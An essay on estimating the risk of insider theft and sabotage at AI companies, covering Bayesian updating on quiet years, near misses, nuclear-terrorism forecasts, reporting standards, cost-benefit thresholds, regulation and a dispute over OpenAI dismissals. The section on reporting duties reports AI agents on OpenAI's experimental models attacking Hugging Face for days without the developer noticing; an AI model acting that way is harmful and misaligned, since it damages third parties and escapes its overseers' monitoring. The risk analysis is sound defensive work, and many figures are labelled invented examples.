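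The assessor also must not count the same evidence twice. Suppose that a panel estimates the probability of an attack at 0.5 percent per facility-year, and the assessor gives this as much weight as a record of one attack in 200 facility-years. Adding 60 past facility-years without an attack would lower the estimate to 1 in 260, or 0.38 percent. But the experts already knew about those years when they answered, so only the time since they answered counts as new evidence.

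## Revising the estimate when nothing happens

An estimate of the risk needs revising each year, usually because no attack has been observed. How much that should lower the estimate depends on whether anyone would have noticed an attack and on how closely the past year resembles the years to come.

### When silence is evidence

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues against taking the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" literally. His test is to compare how probable an observation is under each of two hypotheses. If finding something would support a hypothesis, then failing to find it must count against that hypothesis, at least slightly. The slogan is still partly right, because the failure is usually weak evidence.

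One of Sober's examples is the search for a fossil intermediate between two living species. Suppose, with invented numbers, that palaeontologists have a 3 percent chance of finding one if the species share an ancestor and a 0.1 percent chance if they do not. Finding the fossil would favour a shared ancestor by 30 to 1, but not finding it would favour separate ancestry by only 1.03 to 1, because most searches would fail either way.

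The empty record for stolen model weights resembles the search for fossils, while the one for burnt-out data centres is much stronger evidence.

It is a mistake to treat an absence of incidents as a sign of danger. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay that quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes, describes a congressional hearing in San Francisco in February 1942. A questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage. Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". But an act of sabotage would surely have increased Warren's suspicion, so the lack of one should have reduced it. A security chief makes the same mistake by arguing that the spies at an AI company must be very good because nobody has caught any. If no spies have been caught, any who exist are more likely to be skilled, but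 it is also less likely that any exist.

Monitoring systems are an exception if they normally produce alerts. A company whose system flags ten harmless downloads a week should worry when it flags none for a month, because the system may have broken or someone may have switched it off.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer challenges the view that missing evidence counts as evidence of absence when people strongly expected to find something. Scientists who study the distant past rarely have such expectations, yet they still appeal to missing evidence. Brewer thinks they are justified because doing so gives them a way to start investigating related assumptions. When a company has no evidence that its model weights were stolen, the assumption most worth investigating is that somebody would have noticed a theft. The company can test this by staging a mock theft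 of a harmless file.

### How much a quiet period counts

If attacks occur at a steady rate, and each has the same chance of becoming public, then the rate of public attacks is the true rate multiplied by the visibility. Under the Poisson model, the probability of seeing none is:

> P(no public case) = exp(−rate × visibility × exposure)

If every attack would become public, the probability of no known attacks in the invented record of 60 facility-years is 89 percent at a yearly rate of 0.2 percent and 30 percent at a yearly rate of 2 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.9 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. The last column of the table is for someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely.

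| Visibility | Chance of silence at 0.2% | Chance of silence at 2% | Ratio | Probability that the lower rate is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 30% | 2.9 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 70% | 1.4 to 1 | 58% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 94% | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |

A visibility of about 1 is right for the destruction of a major site, and 0.05 might suit hidden behaviour planted in a model. In the second case, 60 facility-years without a detected attack should barely change the assessor's estimate.

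The gamma-Poisson estimate needs the same correction. The assessor multiplies the exposure by the visibility before adding it, so 60 facility-years at a visibility of 0.3 count as 18. Jeffreys' method then gives a rate of 2.8 percent a year instead of 0.83 percent.

The formula contains only the product of rate and visibility, so a rate of 2 percent with a visibility of 0.1 makes a year without reported attacks as likely as a rate of 0.2 percent with a visibility of 1. An assessor cannot tell these two possibilities apart by observing more such years, and has to estimate visibility from other evidence, such as mock thefts or surveys of how many incidents employers handle privately.

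The chance that a theft is publicly known also depends on how long ago it happened, since cases take time to become public. Suppose the 60 facility-years consist of 20 each in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and a theft in those years would have had a 50, 30 and 10 percent chance, respectively, of becoming public by now. The record then counts as 10 + 6 + 2 = 18 facility-years. If no theft from 2026 has become public two years later, that year's 20 facility-years will count as 10 instead of 2.

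### A test on nuclear forecasts

Forecasts of nuclear attack are the best historical test of these methods. Nobody could overlook a nuclear explosion in a city, so visibility is close to 1. Some of the forecasts are about twenty years old, and as of December 2026 no such attack has happened.

For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), Senator Richard Lugar sent questions to 132 specialists and received 85 replies. One question asked for the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world within ten years, whoever carried it out. The 79 people who answered it gave an average of 29.2 percent and a median of 20 percent. Without the four who said 100 percent, the average would have been about 25 percent. Lugar stressed that this was not a scientific poll.

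To update the average, an assessor has to turn it into a prior. The simplest choice is a gamma curve with *a* equal to 1, which makes the probability of at least one attack in the next ten years:

> 10 / (10 + b)

For the probability of an attack within a decade to equal 29.2 percent, *b* has to be about 24 years, as if the experts had seen one attack in 24 years. After 21 years without an attack, *b* rises to about 45 and the probability for the next decade falls to about 18 percent. If we start from the median instead, the probability falls from 20 to 14 percent.

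Under this prior, there was a 54 percent chance of seeing no attack in 21 years, so that outcome is not very surprising and does not justify a larger cut to the estimate.

The size of the cut also depends on how firmly the experts held their views, which Lugar did not ask. A firmer prior, with *a* equal to 4 and *b* equal to 111, matches the same average, but 21 years without an attack lower it only to 25 percent. We can't tell from the survey's other answers which prior is better. The experts' average for the next five years was 16.4 percent, while the first prior gives 17.1 percent and the firmer one 16.2. Anyone who plans to update a panel's estimate should therefore ask the experts in advance how far ten years without an attack would lower it.

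The experts were even more worried about a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material. On average, they gave a 39.8 percent chance that terrorists would use one against a major part of a city within ten years. That has not happened either, and the simpler prior lowers the estimate to about 22 percent.

Richard Garwin's estimate fits the years since he made it much less well. He told Congress in March 2007 that the risk of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20 percent a year. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of 19 years without such an explosion would have been 0.8^19, or about 1.4 percent. Garwin added that the risk could be 10 percent a year, which would make that chance about 14 percent.

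Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear policy, argued in *Dick & Matt on the P(Terror Farm)* (Arms Control Wonk, 2007) that the probability was about ten times lower than Garwin's figure. At 2 percent a year, the chance of 19 quiet years is 68 percent, so the record favours Lewis over Garwin by about 47 to 1. Someone who in 2007 was 90 percent sure of Garwin's figure, and gave the other 10 percent to Lewis's, should now be about 16 percent sure of Garwin's.

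### Wrong, unlucky or acted upon

A predicted disaster may not happen because the risk was overestimated, because an unlikely run of quiet years occurred by chance, or because people acted on the warning. The calculations above cannot distinguish between these explanations, but other evidence can help.

Some of that evidence is in Lugar's own survey and suggests that the experts were too pessimistic. Lugar also asked how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 20 years. The average answer was 7.5, and 60 of the 63 experts who replied expected at least two. By mid-2025 there had been at most one, North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006. The question works like the seed questions in Cooke's method, and the group did badly on it. Their error about the spread of weapons is a reason to lower their figure for attacks further than the years without an attack would alone,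 though it does not prove that figure wrong.

Michael Krepon, who took part in the survey, noted in *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that the worst had not happened so far. To explain the pessimism, he quoted the political scientist Richard Betts, who said the people interested in the question were "those inclined to be worried about it".

Graham Allison has defended his forecast of nuclear terrorism partly by appealing to chance. In 2004, he judged that terrorists would more likely than not explode a nuclear bomb within a decade. He bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that it would happen by the end of 2014, and lost. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, a 2018 article looking back on the forecast, he compares it to a coin with a 51 percent chance of landing heads. One toss that lands tails reveals very little about the coin, and he argues that it would take a lifetime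 without such an attack to show statistically that he had been wrong.

Allison is right that one quiet decade is weak evidence, but an assessor can revise an estimate long before anything has refuted it. A quiet decade is about twice as likely under a forecast of 5 percent per decade as under his forecast of 51 percent or higher. In the same article, he gave the same odds for the decade ending in 2024, which was also quiet. Together, the two quiet decades are almost four times as likely under the 5 percent forecast as under his.

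His other defence is that people reduced the risk. The 2004 forecast assumed that governments would stay "on autopilot", as he put it in The Washington Times, and do no more than they were already doing. They did much more. The number of countries with material usable in nuclear weapons fell from 38 in 2009 to 24 in 2016. More than fifty civilian research reactors closed or switched to a fuel that is useless for bombs. Ukraine announced in 2012 that the last of its weapons-usable material had been removed, two years before Russia seized Crimea.

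These measures may have prevented an attack, but they don't explain why the second forecast also failed. Allison wrote it from the perspective of late 2017, after weighing those improvements against setbacks such as North Korea's growing arsenal. Three of the ten years had already passed, so a 51 percent chance by the end of 2024 implied a risk of almost 10 percent a year over the remaining years, compared with about 7 percent in his 2004 forecast. He admitted in the article that he might have "slipped from analysis to advocacy".

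Records of attempts would help to show whether years without a successful attack are due to better security or an exaggerated forecast. If security is the reason, there should be signs of people trying and failing. If hardly anyone tried, the forecast was probably too high, although good security may also have discouraged people from trying.

A panel assessing the risk from AI insiders can avoid some of this trouble by giving two probabilities, one for a company that keeps its present defences and one for a company that makes specified improvements. In 2030 the assessor can score whichever forecast applies. A forecast that holds only "if nothing changes" is almost impossible to score, because some conditions always change.

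### Why old quiet years count for less

The nuclear calculation treats a quiet 2006 as equal to a quiet 2026. AI companies have changed too quickly for that. An assessor can allow for the changes by judging how dangerous each past year was compared with the coming one, and multiplying that year's exposure by the result. Here is the record of 60 facility-years again, with invented values for the danger:

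| Year | Facility-years | Visibility so far | Danger relative to 2027 | Worth, in 2027 facility-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2026 | 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | | | 7 |

Sixty facility-years without a known attack now count as seven, and they favour a yearly rate of 0.2 percent over one of 2 percent by only 1.13 to 1. Outsiders can see most clearly the year that least resembles 2027.

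The relative danger of past years is a judgement, but some of the reasons for it are clear. A thief in 2023 could not have stolen a model able to find unknown flaws in major operating systems, because no company had one. More valuable models also give foreign intelligence services more reason to recruit an employee. These changes matter most for theft of weights and much less for sabotage by an angry engineer, whose grievance has little to do with what the model can do.

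Counting exposure in person-years accounts for growth in staff, but not for how long each person has worked at the company. Most known insiders turned after they joined, so a company that hired most of its staff in the last two years has had little chance to see what they do after five years of missed promotions, debts or approaches from outsiders.

New motives, such as hostility to AI, can also make past years a poor guide. Prosecutors allege that on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026), he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down. Police found him with kerosene and a document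 that called for killing the heads of AI companies.

OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with* (2026) reports that the accused man had written of "our impending extinction" and that nobody was hurt in the attack. He faces state and federal charges and is presumed innocent. In July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026).

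Nothing in these accounts suggests that Moreno-Gama was an insider, so his case bears only on how likely an insider is to attempt an attack. If the allegations are true, fear of AI has led one person to violence, and an employee could have the same fear. But many people who work on AI worry about its dangers, and hardly any of them will attack anything, so such worry would be as useless a warning sign in an individual as lateness or a quarrel with the boss.

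The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) found that online threats to sabotage AI data centres had multiplied over the previous year. People who made or supported these threats were angry about jobs, the environment or the wealth of technology executives, among other things. Guards and electricians at a data centre often live nearby and may share their neighbours' complaints about noise and electricity bills. The Center, which studies extremism, gives no count of the threats, and most online threats come to nothing. An assessor estimating the risk of physical destruction could reasonably use the threats to rate earlier years as less dangerous than the present, but has no basis for a precise figure.

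Quiet years are also evidence only about the defences in place at the time. Suppose that insiders attempt a theft in 5 percent of facility-years and that security stops 96 percent of the attempts. Successful thefts then occur in 0.2 percent of facility-years, and a company will probably see many quiet years. If its managers conclude that the danger is small and relax the controls, so that 40 percent of attempts succeed, the rate rises to 2 percent. They would have found no warning of this in the public record. Airlines faced the same difficulty when they dropped the rule requiring two people in the cockpit at all times.

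### Counting near misses

Failed attempts are more common than successful ones, so they can reveal a change in the risk much sooner, but they can also mislead people who experience them. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers judge near misses as successes and therefore feel safer, although the statistical risk may be just as high. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later dangers and take more risks.

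The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, explains that researchers distinguish "resilient" near misses, in which good prevention averted an accident, from "vulnerable" ones, in which luck did. The same event can look like either. Suppose a colleague returns to the office for a forgotten phone and finds an engineer copying model weights. A manager could praise the alert staff or ask what would have happened if the colleague had remembered the phone. According to AIHA, most people find near misses reassuring, and safety professionals are almost alone in routinely seeing them as warnings.

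An assessor can avoid choosing between these readings by updating two numbers separately, the rate of attempts and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose the prior for attempts is equivalent to having seen one attempt in 200 facility-years, and the prior for success is equivalent to having seen one success in five attempts. Together they give a theft rate of 0.1 percent a year. Over the next 60 facility-years, security staff stop two attempts.

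The attempt rate rises to 3 in 260, or 1.15 percent. The chance of success falls to 1 in 7, or 14 percent. Multiplying the two gives about 0.16 percent, so the estimate has risen by almost two-thirds even after crediting the defences for both arrests. If there had been no attempts, it would have fallen to 0.08 percent.

A near miss can lower the estimate if the assessor already has good evidence on how often attempts occur. If there had been ten attempts in 2,000 facility-years, for example, two foiled attempts in another 60 would barely change the attempt rate. They would mostly be evidence of how well the defences work, and the estimate would fall from 0.1 to about 0.08 percent. Foiled attempts can therefore reassure a company that stops phishing emails every day, but they should not reassure one that has just caught its first thief.

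The assessor can count an attempt that failed only through bad luck as a partial success. Suppose one of the two thieves got past every control and failed only because a storage device broke. If the same attempt would have succeeded eight times out of ten, it counts as 0.8 of a success. The chance of success then rises to 26 percent and the theft rate to 0.3 percent, three times the starting figure. Estimating how often the attempt would have succeeded takes some technical knowledge, and the company's own security staff may be too generous to themselves, so it helps to have an outsider do it.

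Counts of near misses depend on how hard a company looks for them. If it starts reviewing its download logs in March and finds three suspicious cases by June, employees have not necessarily become less trustworthy. The assessor should record every change in monitoring next to the counts and compare periods with similar monitoring. Cases with an unclear outcome need a provisional label. The OpenAI recorder case, which is still awaiting trial, could turn out to be a near miss for theft of secrets, or a successful theft if someone outside the company heard a recording.

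### Rules written in advance

With enough ingenuity, people can fit any event to the view they already hold. A quiet year can show that the defences work or that the thieves are careful, and a foiled theft can be a reason for more spending or for less. An assessor can limit this by writing down, before the year begins, how each kind of event will change the estimate. For theft of weights, the rules could look like this:

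| Event | Effect on the estimate | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A year passes with no public case | Lowers it slightly | Add the year's exposure, multiplied by visibility and relative danger |
| A court or the developer confirms a theft | Raises it sharply | Add one attack |
| A credible allegation appears | Raises it | Add the probability that it is true, and correct this as the case proceeds |
| A company stops an attempt | Usually raises it | Update the attempt rate and the chance of success separately |
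| An old theft comes to light | Raises it | Add it to the year in which it happened, and reconsider the visibility of every year |
| Staff miss a mock theft | Raises it | Raise the chance of success and lower the visibility |
| Staff catch more mock thefts than last year | Lowers it | Reduce the chance of success for coming years only |
| A developer trains a much more valuable model | Raises it | Reduce the relative danger of all earlier years |
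| A company halves its access list | Lowers it | Halve the employees' own attempts, but not those by outside recruiters |

The rules are worth testing on hypothetical events before they are adopted. With a prior equivalent to one attack in 1,000 facility-years, a confirmed theft in the next 20 facility-years would raise the estimate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Many assessors would find that too small an increase after the first catastrophic theft in the industry's history. A prior equivalent to 0.1 attacks in 100 facility-years gives the same starting estimate, but one theft in the same period would raise it to 0.92 percent. The estimate also falls faster under this prior when nothing happens. Twenty facility-years without an attack would lower it to 0.083 percent, compared with 0.098 percent under the first prior. An assessor who wants the estimate to rise sharply after a theft but barely fall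 when nothing happens would need a different kind of prior, such as one that gives some probability to a much higher rate.

The rules should also specify when to review the estimate. Once a year is enough in quiet periods, because a few more months without a reported incident hardly change the estimate. Some events should trigger a review within days, including a confirmed theft at any developer, a foreign intelligence service's approach to an employee, and a decision to give many more people access to the weights. New accusations in the press can usually wait until the complaint or the company's statement is available, since early reports of the ByteDance case exaggerated the damage.

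The rules will sometimes produce a result that the assessor finds absurd. It is then reasonable to change them, as long as the assessor records the date and the reason and also reports the result under the old rules.

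## Reporting the estimate and deciding what to do

An estimate affects security only if someone uses it to choose defences. That person will probably read a few sentences and skip the calculation, so those sentences have to show how large the risk is and how much evidence supports the figure.

### Wording the estimate

Intelligence analysts also have to report uncertain judgements to busy people. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes a "probability yardstick" that gives each standard term a numerical range. For example, "remote chance" means up to about 5 percent, and "highly unlikely" means about 10 to 20 percent.

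The terms mean little without a period and a number of sites. Suppose the yearly rate of attack is 0.83 percent per facility:

| Scope | Chance of at least one attack | UK term |
|---|---|---|
| One facility, one year | 0.8% | Remote chance |
| 20 facilities, one year | 15% | Highly unlikely |
| 20 facilities, ten years | 81% | Highly likely |

The lowest term is also too broad for this subject. A yearly risk of 0.01 percent and one of 4 percent are both a "remote chance", though a company should respond to them very differently. The number should therefore appear next to the term. People also interpret official terms differently. "Realistic possibility" means 40 to 50 percent on the UK yardstick, but Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that it had the widest spread of interpretations of any phrase in a public quiz.

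Confidence is separate from probability. A forecaster can be highly confident that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in the same figure for an unfamiliar football team's chance of winning, because one injury report could change it. ODNI's *ICD 203*, a directive for US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to explain both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. Part of the reason is the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which the National Intelligence University lists among those that used confidence terms without explaining them. Congress responded in 2004 by ordering checks on how analysts express uncertainty.

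A good finding also identifies the assumption that matters most. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* ask analysts to understand what would follow if their assumptions were wrong, and ODNI wants them to list signs that would make them more or less certain. Delaney and colleagues recommend that AI companies' risk reports include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions.

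A short finding about theft of weights could read:

> There is about a 0.4 percent chance (a "remote chance" on the UK yardstick) that an insider at this facility will steal the complete weights of a covered model during 2027. The chance that a court, a government or the developer confirms such a theft by the end of 2029 is about 0.2 percent. Under other reasonable assumptions, the chance of a theft is between 0.3 and 2 percent. Our confidence in these estimates is low. No theft of this kind was publicly known on 5 December 2026, but thefts can stay hidden and models have become more valuable, so we count the 60 facility-years on record as only seven. Most of the evidence comes from an older industry, and the estimate depends most on how closely AI facilities resemble it. If that industry's record deserves only a tenth of the weight we gave it, the chance of a theft is 2 percent. A confirmed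 theft at any developer would prompt an immediate review.

The figures come from the invented examples in earlier sections. The older industry had ten attacks in 20,000 facility-years, which the assessor triples to 30 because AI facilities screen their staff less thoroughly. With a weight of 0.01 and Jeffreys' half an attack, the estimate is (0.5 + 0.3) / (7 + 200), or 0.39 percent. Without the tripling, it is 0.29 percent. With the tripling and a weight of 0.001, it is 1.96 percent. For the chance of confirmation, the assessor assumes that half of all thefts become public within two or three years. The range covers only the assumptions the assessor tried, so the true rate could lie outside it.

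### Break-even analysis

A manager can make some decisions without a precise probability. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, calculate how likely an attack would have to be for a security measure to pay for itself:

> break-even probability = yearly cost / (loss × share of risk removed)

Suppose that closer monitoring of everyone who handles the weights costs $20 million a year and prevents half of all thefts, and that a theft would do $5 billion of harm. The monitoring prevents more harm on average than it costs if the probability of a theft is above a threshold of $20 million / ($5 billion × 0.5), or 0.8 percent a year. The manager only has to judge whether the risk is above or below that threshold.

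Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, a specialist in infrastructure reliability, applied this method to the rise in US domestic security spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they put at $75 billion a year. They assumed that the extra money removed half the risk. The spending would then be justified only if the country, without any defences, would face 300 attacks a year on the scale of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, or three attacks the size of 11 September every four years. They considered this implausible. The FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget was easier to justify. If the bureau removed 90 percent of the risk, one attack the size of 11 September every 60 years would be enough.

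In the specimen finding, the best estimate of 0.4 percent is below the 0.8 percent threshold, but the range extends well above it. The manager should therefore use the average of the plausible rates, weighted by how likely each is to be right. If the true rate has a one-in-three chance of being 2 percent and a two-in-three chance of being 0.4 percent, the average is 0.93 percent, which is above the threshold, so the monitoring is just worth its cost. *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (Mueller and Stewart 2014) likewise argues that officials should rely mainly on average estimates rather than worst cases.

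The probability has to cover the same sites as the cost. If the $20 million protected four facilities, each with an independent 0.4 percent risk, the combined probability would be about 1.6 percent and the monitoring would easily be worth its cost.

Cheaper measures should come first. Suppose the company could remove a third of the risk by shortening its access list, at a cost of $2 million a year. That would be worth the cost if the risk were above 0.12 percent. The whole range in the finding is higher than that, so the company can go ahead without settling the dispute about the older industry. But the monitoring would then halve a smaller risk, and adding it would be worth the cost only if the original risk were at least 1.2 percent. The average estimate is 0.93 percent, so the monitoring is no longer justified. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of shopping centres in which getting people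 to report suspicious packages reduced the risk by 60 percent, while costly bag searches at the entrances reduced it by only 15 percent.

### When harm is irreversible or falls on outsiders

A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little. Suppose a theft would cause $5 billion in harm, and the company would bear $1 billion of it through lost business and the cost of its response, while people outside the company would bear the rest. The company would pay for the monitoring only if the risk were above 4 percent. For society as a whole, the monitoring is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.8 percent. At a risk of 2 percent, the company would therefore turn down monitoring that is worth buying for society.

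This is a good argument for governments to require or help fund some defences. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Several of them work for a firm that sells security services to AI companies, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations. But the argument about outsiders does not depend on who makes it.

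Irreversible harm is a more difficult case because a company can cancel its monitoring next year but can't recall a stolen model. People also reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin. A family might pay $1,000 a year to insure against a 0.2 percent chance of losing a $300,000 house, although the average loss is only $600. Society has an even stronger reason to pay extra if stolen weights could help someone kill many people.

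The objection is that this reasoning can justify almost anything. If the assumed loss rises from $5 billion to $500 billion, the risk needed to justify the monitoring falls from 0.8 to 0.008 percent, and hardly anyone could show that the actual risk is lower. In Mueller and Stewart's table, the extra $75 billion a year would be worthwhile if it halved the risk of a $5 trillion nuclear explosion in New York that would otherwise happen about once every 33 years. *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Schneier, 2011) quotes an earlier abstract in which they accuse officials of "probability neglect", partly for concentrating on worst cases.

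They also reply, more practically, that people who fear a nuclear attack should pay for measures aimed at that danger, such as tracking nuclear material, because most other security spending would do little to prevent an atomic explosion. Similarly, an AI company that fears the theft of a model has a much better reason to tighten control of the weights than to put more guards at every office. The company could instead spend the money on making its models safer, which may also prevent irreversible harm.

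Irreversibility therefore justifies a higher value for the loss, but the company should choose that value before looking at the result. A study for the US Department of Homeland Security suggested counting deaths from dreaded and uncontrollable risks at perhaps twice the usual value. Doubling the $5 billion loss would cut the threshold for the monitoring to 0.4 percent, roughly the best estimate in the finding. If a measure pays only when the company values the loss a thousand times higher, the estimated probability has almost no influence on the decision, and the measure's supporters should say so.

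### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from their internal use of the models. Developers must also report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues describe the text of the two laws as substantially identical. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a company can comply with a weak one. A plan could even leave out the employees with the most access, as Anthropic's 2025 security standard did.

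Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves, and describe their security measures to the European AI Office. Developers that don't sign aren't bound by the code, but they must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity.

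Reporting duties can make a future absence of known incidents more informative, but only for the kinds of incident that they cover and that companies detect. Suppose that companies detect 60 percent of thefts and that half of those become public, so visibility is 0.3. If the law required companies to report every theft they detected, and regulators published the totals, visibility would double to 0.6. Sixty facility-years with no publicly known theft would then favour a yearly rate of 0.2 percent over one of 2 percent by 1.9 to 1, compared with 1.4 to 1 before.

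SB 53 will probably achieve much less than that for theft of weights, because its reporting duty covers only thefts that lead to death or injury. The EU code's short deadlines could help more if a theft counts as a serious incident before anyone is hurt.

A company also cannot report an attack it has not noticed. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The case does not belong in the record of human insider attacks, but an employee could exploit the same gap in monitoring.

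The reports may also be hard to compare. The Foundation for American Innovation found that widely used security standards lack a common vocabulary for theft of model weights, tampering with saved copies of the model and sabotage of training. One company might report a "data loss" where another would report a stolen model.

Regulators may have reports of insider incidents that never became public. If companies report these incidents in confidence, as Delaney and colleagues propose, regulators could still publish a yearly count for each type. Outside assessors would learn more from a published count of zero than from an absence of news stories, especially if regulators also published the number of companies required to report.

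### The costs of overestimating the risk

Security measures cost more than the security department spends. If new approval rules take 40 hours a year from each of 2,000 employees whose time is worth $250 an hour, the company loses another $20 million a year. That would double the cost of the monitoring in the earlier example and raise the threshold from 0.8 to 1.6 percent. The loss could be larger if the rules keep researchers from learning about each other's work, because a safety team that cannot examine a model may miss a fault in it.

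Exaggerating the threat also carries little risk for the person who does it. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows's remark that a politician who favours ever more security "can never be proven 'wrong'". If no attack follows, the measures seem to have worked, and if one does, the country seems to need more of them. A security chief at an AI company has the same incentive, which is a good reason to set the rules in advance for revising the estimate.

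Another danger is suspicion by nationality. Both American cases in the AI register involve engineers with ties to foreign countries, and some managers may conclude that they should watch everyone from those countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 employees of one nationality attempted a theft each year, compared with 1 in 10,000 other employees. Suspecting everyone of that nationality would still be wrong for 999 out of 1,000 of them. It would also draw attention away from people like Bruce Ivins, the American scientist whom the Justice Department blamed for the anthrax letters. Japanese officials also misjudged people by nationality when they thought their compatriots too loyal for terrorism.

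Such suspicion can also weaken security. Egor Kriuchkov chose a Russian-speaking employee at Tesla, and the plot failed because that employee reported it. People whose employer treats them as suspects have less reason to come forward, and foreign intelligence services are likely to approach some of them. It is fairer and more useful to vet everyone with access to the weights in the same way, and to ask about specific pressures such as debts, threats to relatives or undisclosed payments.

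### The dismissals at OpenAI

Strict rules about information can also discourage people from raising safety concerns. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a company is enforcing its rules or retaliating. The company dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

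OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it has not published the details.

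The three dispute this. Korbak says the company told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they did not. Balesni worked with other companies on ensuring that advanced models can still be monitored. The researchers' joint letter of 8 October says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

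The letter also denies that they leaked concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site. They fear that the dismissals will make colleagues afraid to speak up and give OpenAI an excuse to restrict outside evaluators. The company had previously dismissed two other researchers for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it was unclear what information those researchers had leaked.

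The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding details about its staff, but outsiders cannot check its account without those details. The researchers have been more specific, but they are defending their reputations. An assessor should leave the dismissals out of the register of insider attacks, since OpenAI has not publicly accused the three of stealing secrets for an outsider or of sabotaging anything. Counting every alleged breach of an information policy as an attack would inflate the estimate, which could then seem to justify even stricter policies.

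The case also matters for the estimate because it may affect how much outsiders hear about future incidents. Employees and independent evaluators are among the few people who can reveal an attack that a company has missed or would prefer to keep private. If they become afraid to talk, a year without reported attacks is weaker evidence of safety. A company can reduce this danger by agreeing in writing what its staff may share with evaluators, giving dismissed employees specific reasons, and letting someone independent of management review any dismissal of safety staff over their handling of information.
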